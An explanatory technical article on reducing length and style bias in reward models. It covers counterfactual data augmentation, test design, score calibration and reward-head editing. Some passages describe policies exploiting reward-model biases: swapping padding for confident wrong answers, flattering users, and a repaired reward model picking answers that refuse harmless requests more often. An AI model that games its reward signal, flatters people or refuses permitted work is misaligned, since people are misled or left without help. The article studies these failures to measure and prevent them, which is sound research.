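Small changes that preserve the meaning can change which answer a reward model prefers, even without a faulty training pair. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench. Some added quotation marks or spaces, others introduced typos or paraphrases, and others targeted code, mathematics or safety. The researchers usually changed both answers in the same way, because adding ten quotation marks, for example, might reasonably lower an answer's score but shouldn't affect which answer is better.

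All ten leading models tested lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. Seven of the ten were reward models that score each answer separately. The most accurate of these on the original questions lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

They then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. With y for the answer, y′ for its paraphrase and s for its human rating, the loss is

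loss = (r(y) − s)² + 10 × (r(y) − r(y′))².

The second term acts like a tie label with a heavy weight. The table shows its effect on accuracy, averaged over the changes that apply to each category.

| Category | Ordinary training: original | Ordinary training: changed | Similar scores for paraphrases: original | Similar scores for paraphrases: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
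| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases also made the model more stable under changes quite different from paraphrasing. On ordinary chat, the accuracy lost to these changes fell from 15.3 points to 7.9. Adding the paraphrases with their original ratings, but without the penalty on score differences, reduced the loss only to 12.2 points, so the penalty helped.

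But accuracy on the original questions fell in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues note that high accuracy on these questions may partly reflect overfitting, in which case losing some of it does little harm. Faulty paraphrases could also have caused the drop, because the penalty discourages the model from noticing when a paraphrase loses a detail. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. On safety, accuracy fell even on the changed questions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

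Llama-3-70B wrote the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the meaning completely the same. Wu and colleagues report that the paraphrases looked reasonable in small manual checks, but that these checks don't strictly guarantee the meaning was preserved. In one of the paper's examples, "Common ocean animals include" becomes "The ocean is home to a variety of creatures, including", which drops the claim that the animals are common.

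Such losses may explain a result on Chat Hard, where the difference between the two answers is often subtle. Paraphrasing lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.6 points and that of the model trained on paraphrases by 6.4 points, so the training barely reduced the drop. If some paraphrases changed which answer was better, the benchmark counted a reward model as wrong when it correctly changed its choice.

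The more stable reward model also selected better answers. With 64 candidates per prompt, or with a policy trained on the selected answers, its answers beat the ordinary model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Among answers within three tokens of each other in length, it won 52% to 58%, so longer answers don't explain the whole gain. But these comparisons had only 100 to 250 examples each, and the judge was Llama-3-70B, which also wrote the paraphrases.

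### When length is part of the content

Some answers have no faithful shorter version. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the instruction is to define an apple in five words while preserving the core meaning of an earlier response. No rewriter can do both if the earlier response also covers the apple's varieties, uses and history.

A rough count of claims can show when a target length is too short. If an answer makes 12 claims that each need at least eight words, a faithful version needs at least 96 words. With a target of 40 words, the rewriter has to drop more than half of the claims. In that case, padding the shorter answer in the pair is safer than shortening the longer one.

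Proofs have a similar minimum. To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², one can check n = 1, then show that adding the next odd number to k² gives

k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)².

Cutting a full proof down to "Use induction" leaves only a hint, so labelling the two a tie would teach the reward model that the proof's steps have no value. Padding the full proof with repetition doesn't change its content. Two versions can therefore differ in length but match in content only if both are at least as long as the shortest complete proof.

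When someone asks for a detailed explanation of how a refrigerator works, shortening the answer removes some of the content they want. A pair of answers with the same length is more useful here, such as a preferred 300-word explanation and a rejected 300-word answer that explains half as much and repeats itself.

Even repetition can be useful content. "Take 10 mg (ten milligrams)" gives the same dose twice, which reduces the risk of misreading it. A beginner may need an idea in two forms, even if an expert finds the second one tedious. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a counterfactual rewrite has no ground truth and is ultimately subjective. For prompts like these, the label should come from the votes of people who would use the answer.

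## Mixing the data, training and testing the result

After checking the pairs, a developer has to decide how many to add. Too few leave the bias in place, and too many can reverse it, as probably happened when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on pairs in which the list lost. Human labels on a fixed set of answers can guide that choice, but they can't show how the new scores will affect a policy, so the final test has to include one.

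### How much to add

Published methods differ widely in the share of the training data that consists of added pairs.

| Method | Share of added pairs |
|---|---|
| Random pairing (Singhal and colleagues) | 20% |
| RRM | about 71% |
| Losing lists (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 75% |
| Padded losing answers (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 100% |
| Length-matched rewrites (Kim and colleagues) | 100% |

The effect of added pairs is hard to predict from their share of the data alone. Zhang and colleagues created a strong preference for bold text by adding pairs that made up 0.7% of the data.

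A developer can also adjust the influence of the added pairs without writing more of them, by giving them a weight w:

loss = average loss on ordinary pairs + w × average loss on added pairs.

Take the length-only model, in which the longer answer won 700 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, and add 1,000 pairs in which the padded version loses. The length bonus is then

b = ln(700 / (300 + 1000w)),

which is zero at w = 0.4. That is the same result as with 400 pairs at full weight, but the model sees more prompts and more kinds of rewriting.

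### Evidence from text classifiers

The case for keeping ordinary pairs in the mixture comes from earlier work on text classification. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. For example, "a dull horror film" might become "a gripping horror film". The word "horror" then appears in both a negative and a positive review, so it no longer helps a classifier predict the label.

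Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did nearly as well on each set as those trained on that set alone. A reward model trained only on rewritten pairs may likewise do worse on ordinary answers.

These edits changed the content that determines the label, so they resemble length-fixed pairs with a changed fact more than padded answers.

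Later results with such data were mixed. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, blame a lack of variety in the edits. They found that the edits teach a model to use the features they change, but can keep it from learning other useful features. The edits can also strengthen shortcuts already present in the data.

The first problem can be reproduced in a small reward model. Suppose annotators care equally about accuracy and completeness. In 750 pairs, one answer is better on both and wins 90% of the time. In another 250, one answer is more accurate and the other more complete, and each wins half the time. The best fit gives both qualities a weight of 1.10. If we then add 1,000 pairs that differ only in one changed fact, with the accurate answer always winning, the weight on accuracy rises to 2.16 and the weight on completeness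 only to 1.28. In the 250 pairs where annotators were evenly split, the model now gives the more accurate answer a 71% chance of winning.

The second problem could arise if a rewriter usually improves an answer by adding a date or a figure, because the reward model might then learn to reward numbers. Using several kinds of edit reduces both risks, so 200 pairs of each of five kinds are probably better than 1,000 pairs of one kind.

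### Testing two groups of pairs

A useful test set contains pairs of ordinary answers that differ clearly in length and have reliable human labels. People preferred the shorter answer in one group of pairs and the longer answer in the other. The table gives invented accuracies for four reward models. The "all pairs" column is based on the assumption that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs.

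| Reward model | Shorter is better | Longer is better | All pairs | Ability | Lean towards length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 25% | 90% | 62.7% | 0.55 | 1.65 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Overcorrected | 90% | 40% | 61.0% | 0.90 | −1.30 |
| Sound | 80% | 82% | 81.2% | 1.45 | 0.07 |

If we test only on pairs in which the shorter answer is better, the overcorrected model looks best, and replacing the biased model with one that guesses seems to double accuracy. The biased model looks best if we test only on pairs in which the longer answer is better. The sound model has the highest accuracy across all pairs, but the biased and overcorrected models score almost the same, even though they have opposite faults.

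The last two columns summarise both groups. With logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and S and L for the accuracies when the shorter and the longer answer is better,

ability = ½ × [logit(L) + logit(S)]

lean = ½ × [logit(L) − logit(S)].

A repair should bring the reward model's bias towards zero without reducing its ability to pick the better response. A model that guesses at random also has zero bias, so a small gap between the groups is not enough to show that the repair worked.

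The comparison works only if the two groups are about equally difficult. A developer can match them on the difference in length and on how strongly people preferred the winner.

Each group needs enough pairs for a reliable comparison. With 400 pairs in each, the two-point gap in the sound model's row has a margin of error of about five and a half points. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports results for pairs in which the preferred answer has less bold text, and the unmodified reward models score exactly 66.67% or 100%, figures that could come from as few as three pairs.

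The same paper includes a real example of overcorrection. The researchers applied the length correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) to two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. They tested the models on RM-Bench, where style favours the right answer in the Easy part and the wrong answer in the Hard part.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
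| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The correction left GRM with nearly equal accuracy on both parts but reversed FsfairX's bias. FsfairX's Hard score rose by 30 points, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, so the Hard score alone would have been misleading.

### Choosing the amount and when to stop

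A developer can find the right amount by training several reward models that differ only in the weight or number of added pairs. The models should start from the same checkpoint and train for the same number of steps, so that a larger dataset doesn't also mean more training. Here is an invented set of results.

| Share of added pairs | Shorter is better | Longer is better | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
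| 0% | 55% | 88% | 55% |
| 10% | 68% | 85% | 68% |
| 20% | 77% | 82% | 77% |
| 40% | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| 70% | 90% | 52% | 52% |

Choosing the amount with the highest score in the last column gives 20%. If the scores of two amounts differ by less than the margin of error, the smaller amount is safer, because any added pair may contain a rewriter's mistake.

Content-fixed pairs provide a second check. If people prefer the longer version in 45% of votes, the reward model's average predicted probability for it should be close to 45%. The log loss on individual votes also shows whether the model has learned which prompts call for the longer version.

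Training should stop when the loss on the same held-out human labels stops falling. Rewritten pairs often share patterns that a model learns quickly, so the loss on them can keep falling after the model has stopped improving on human judgements. The loss on tied pairs never reaches zero, so a plateau there is expected.

Another rule limits how much a repair may reduce ordinary accuracy. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a limit when editing a finished reward model, choosing the edit that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on 13,172 held-out pairs within the limit. For augmentation, a developer could increase the weight on the added pairs until accuracy falls by, say, half a point. But the limit has to apply to each group separately, because gains on one can hide losses on the other.

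A developer who uses the held-out labels to choose among ten amounts of augmented data and several stopping points is likely to pick a combination that scores well on those labels partly by luck, so the final measurement needs labels on new prompts.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A policy changes which answers the reward model has to score. Suppose the policy can write four kinds of answer, and a repair to the reward model lowers only the scores of padded answers.

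| Answer | True value | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Padded and correct | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Concise, confident and wrong | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Concise and vague | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Now optimise three starting policies against these scores, using the formula for the best policy with β at 0.1.

| Starting policy | True value of optimised policy, before repair | After repair | Confident wrong answers, before and after |
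|---|---|---|---|
| 50% concise and correct, 50% padded | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0%, 0% |
| 10% concise and correct, 50% padded, 40% confident and wrong | 0.63 | 0.18 | 22%, 79% |
| 50% padded, 50% vague | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0%, 0% |

All three policies write fewer padded answers after the repair. The first improves, the second mostly replaces padding with confident mistakes (bias substitution), and the third gets worse without exploiting a new bias (overcorrection). Testing on a fixed set of answers would give identical results in all three cases, because the reward models and the answers are the same.

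Lamparth and colleagues (May 2026) prove a more general version. They vary only the starting policy and keep the reward model, the repair, the test data and the true reward fixed. Their four starting policies lead respectively to success, success with some growth in another bias, substitution and overcorrection. Any score computed from the fixed data is the same for all four, even if it uses the true reward of every test answer. Adding harder pairs or more attributes to the test set does not help.

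The theorem shows only that such cases exist, so ordinary tests can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. Fixed tests can therefore help a developer discard poor reward models before the policy runs, which take more compute.

A second theorem states that measuring the optimised policies before and after the repair does distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which depend only on the change in true reward and the changes in the other biases. The practical difficulty is measuring true reward and listing the biases that matter.

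### Shorter answers and more mistakes

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a Skywork reward model, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies with each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
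|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the larger penalty, answers became 17% shorter and accuracy on open factual questions fell by 15 points. The policy's stated confidence in its answers also rose slightly. Without the penalty, neither accuracy nor confidence changed much, so RLHF alone did not cause these effects. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.

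The evidence that the length penalty causes harm is stronger than the evidence for how it does so. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty removes hedging, which reward models already tend to mark down, and that the policy then exploits confidence instead of length. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy. They did not directly test whether the optimised policy relied more on confidence, and training for brevity may have damaged factual recall in some other way. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one dataset.

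The experiment used a length penalty, not augmented data, so it doesn't show whether augmentation would have the same effect. The penalty subtracts reward for every token on every prompt and leaves the reward model's other preferences unchanged. Augmentation changes the reward model itself, and could raise or lower its preference for confidence depending on the pairs. For instance, if the rewriter's padding is mostly hedges, labelling padded answers as worse could teach the model to penalise uncertainty.

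Length also correlates with flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. A reward model that favours short answers could therefore also favour agreement, although the flattery tests in the GRPO experiment found no significant change.

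### Where the augmentation papers stand

Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None gave enough evidence that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Twelve improved a policy but did not measure enough other biases. The remaining 13 did not clearly measure how the repair affected policy quality.

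The main augmentation papers are in the group of twelve, which the survey calls closest to success.

| Work | Evidence of a better policy | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Higher length-controlled win rate and shorter answers | Length was the only bias tracked, and it was one of the targets |
| Kim and colleagues | Higher length-controlled win rate and shorter answers | Other biases, and reward-model accuracy when the longer answer is better |
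| Crome | Length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, against 52.4% with the ordinary reward model | Most other biases, though the researchers measured length and refusals |
| Response-conditioned training | Better policies after PPO | Other biases in the policy |

The policy responses that Crome selected refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than those the ordinary reward model selected. The five works with a loss of quality include Singhal and colleagues' length balancing, which lowered quality on RLCD.

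This classification means that evidence is missing, not that the methods failed. The standard is also hard to meet, because no list of biases can be complete. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even a thorough test can rule out substitution only among the attributes it measures.

### Testing the optimised policy

The policy test compares the original and repaired reward models under the same optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-N selection or a short run of PPO or GRPO, with at least two starting policies from different model families.

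1. Train or select with each reward model, using the same prompts, candidates and settings.
2. Measure quality with something other than the reward model, such as factual accuracy, code tests and blind human comparisons. A language-model judge may share the reward model's biases.
3. Measure length, stated confidence, hedging, flattery and formatting in the policies' answers, whether or not the added pairs targeted them.
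4. Record the spread of the reward scores before and after the repair.
5. If quality falls, repeat the test with fewer added pairs or a lower weight.

The fourth step matters because halving every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. Tie labels pull scores together and could also shrink the gaps between other answers. The policy might then write shorter answers only because it has moved less from its starting point. Rescaling the scores to their original spread and repeating the run would separate this effect from a real change in preferences.

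The fifth step adapts a test that Lamparth and colleagues propose for repairs with adjustable strength. If a weaker repair improves the policy and the full one harms it, the full repair is too strong. If the repair harms the policy at every strength, it is removing something useful, such as the extra content in longer answers.

### Repairs that leave the training data alone

The simplest alternative is to correct the scores after the reward model has produced them. Huang and colleagues assume that

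observed score = true score + bias(length).

One method estimates the average score of answers at each length by fitting a smooth curve, then subtracts that average from each answer's score. Suppose a 300-word answer scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer scores 1.2. If answers of those lengths average 1.5 and 0.5, the corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

The method needs no training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. When Huang and colleagues combined it with a simple length penalty, average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.1 points across 33 reward models. Labeling data for DPO with the curve alone raised length-controlled win rates by roughly 7 to 9.5 points.

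The correction relies on the assumption that true quality does not vary with length in the scored collection. If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes that difference in quality, and subtracting the curve removes it. The curve can also mix differences between prompts with differences between answers. In a test by Lamparth and colleagues on open-ended prompts, the correction lowered the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. With best-of-N selection, the chosen answers got worse for two of the five reward models and better for two. They used one setting for all five models, so tuning might have prevented some of the losses.

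They also tested the correction by Fein and colleagues, which removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. It improved selection on open-ended prompts for four of the five models. With the Allen Institute model, the corrected version's selections won only 46.2% of comparisons against the uncorrected version's. Yet the same kind of correction had helped that model with verbose mathematics answers. This suggests that a correction can do well on fixed pairs but make a policy's selected answers worse, although the two tests used different kinds of prompt. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so an independent comparison of the two corrections would be useful.

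Another approach, from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, is to find neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, bold text or one of three other attributes, and replace that activity with a typical value while the model scores an answer. This changed fewer than 2% of neurons and avoided the large reversals in the RM-Bench table, but it did little to remove the bias. Accuracy on the Hard part rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX.

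Policies trained on labels from the altered reward models did somewhat better. Their length-controlled win rates rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model, and their plain win rates rose in three of the four. The researchers report no repeated runs, so the smallest gains could be noise.

In one of their comparisons, length corrections also increased the use of exclamation marks. A Gemma policy trained with GRM's labels averaged 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. A length penalty raised that to 0.66, and the correction from Huang and colleagues raised it to 0.62. With FsfairX's labels, neither correction increased exclamation marks. This is weak evidence of bias substitution, but it shows why the policy test should count attributes that seem unimportant.

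### Editing the reward head

BiasReducer, released in September 2026, changes only the last layer of a reward model. That layer multiplies the model's internal representation h by a list of weights w, so the score is w · h plus a constant. For an attribute such as length, the method finds a direction C in which h varies with that attribute, then computes

w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C.

If w is (2, 1), C is (1, 0) and λ is 0.5, the reward model's new weights are (1, 1). The weight on the first direction is halved and the weight on the second is unchanged. With λ at 1, the first weight would be zero.

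Liu and colleagues prepare edits for seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. For each new dataset, they choose edits according to how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change them. Choosing the edits requires the new answers and their scores but no human labels. Preparing them requires rewritten answers for most attributes, so the rewriter's mistakes can still affect the method.

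They compared BiasReducer with two kinds of fine-tuning on five reward models. The table gives average gains in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Repair | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on intervention pairs | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| RRM-style fine-tuning | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| BiasReducer, several edits | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |

The intervention pairs are counterfactual pairs for the same attributes, mixed with ordinary preference data. Their effect on RM-Bench-Hard ranged from a gain of 7.1 points for one reward model to a loss of 0.8 for another.

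BiasReducer's developers built both baselines themselves. They adapted RRM to continue training finished reward models instead of training a new one, as the original method does. Unlike the baselines, BiasReducer also adjusted its edits to each benchmark's answers. The results therefore show that head editing can beat these versions of augmentation, but they don't show whether it beats a carefully tuned mixture. On JudgeBiasBench, RRM-style training did better than BiasReducer for two of the five models.

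The largest gains also come from one-sided tests. In RM-Bench-Hard, the preferred answer has the plainer style. In Arena-StyleConflict, people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A model overcorrected to favor short, plain answers could do very well on both. The accuracy budget on held-out data limits this risk, but accuracy on pairs in which the longer answer was preferred would measure it directly.

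Training policies with the edited reward model gave encouraging results. After GRPO, a Qwen policy averaged 285 words and a quality rating of 4.53 out of 10, compared with 331 words and 4.29 with the unedited reward model. A Llama policy's answers also became shorter, with almost no change in quality, and both policies flattered users less. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated only quality, verbosity and flattery, so stated confidence and factual accuracy remain untested.

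### When each repair makes sense

A reward model doesn't need correcting for length bias if its scores barely change with length among answers to the same prompt and its accuracy is similar in both test groups. This may be true of some newer reward models on ordinary answers.

Post-hoc calibration suits a developer who can see only the scores, or who needs a quick correction for one narrow kind of request. It is a poor choice when requests vary widely. A length penalty in policy training makes sense when the aim is simply shorter answers, provided the developer checks factual accuracy as the penalty increases.

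Neuron interventions and head editing work better when the developer can access the model's internals but lacks the resources to retrain it. They are easy to undo, and the developer can try several strengths in a day. If the existing data already contains many pairs in which good answers are short or plain, the developer can reweight those pairs instead of using the rewriter.

Augmentation is worth its cost when the reward model has to learn something new. Added pairs can teach it to detect when a fact is wrong, a step is missing or a beginner needs a longer explanation, which subtracting a length bonus cannot do. The pairs must cover all these cases and be labelled correctly. A developer who already plans to train a new reward model also avoids most of the extra training cost, and can spend more of the budget on human labels for the two test groups.
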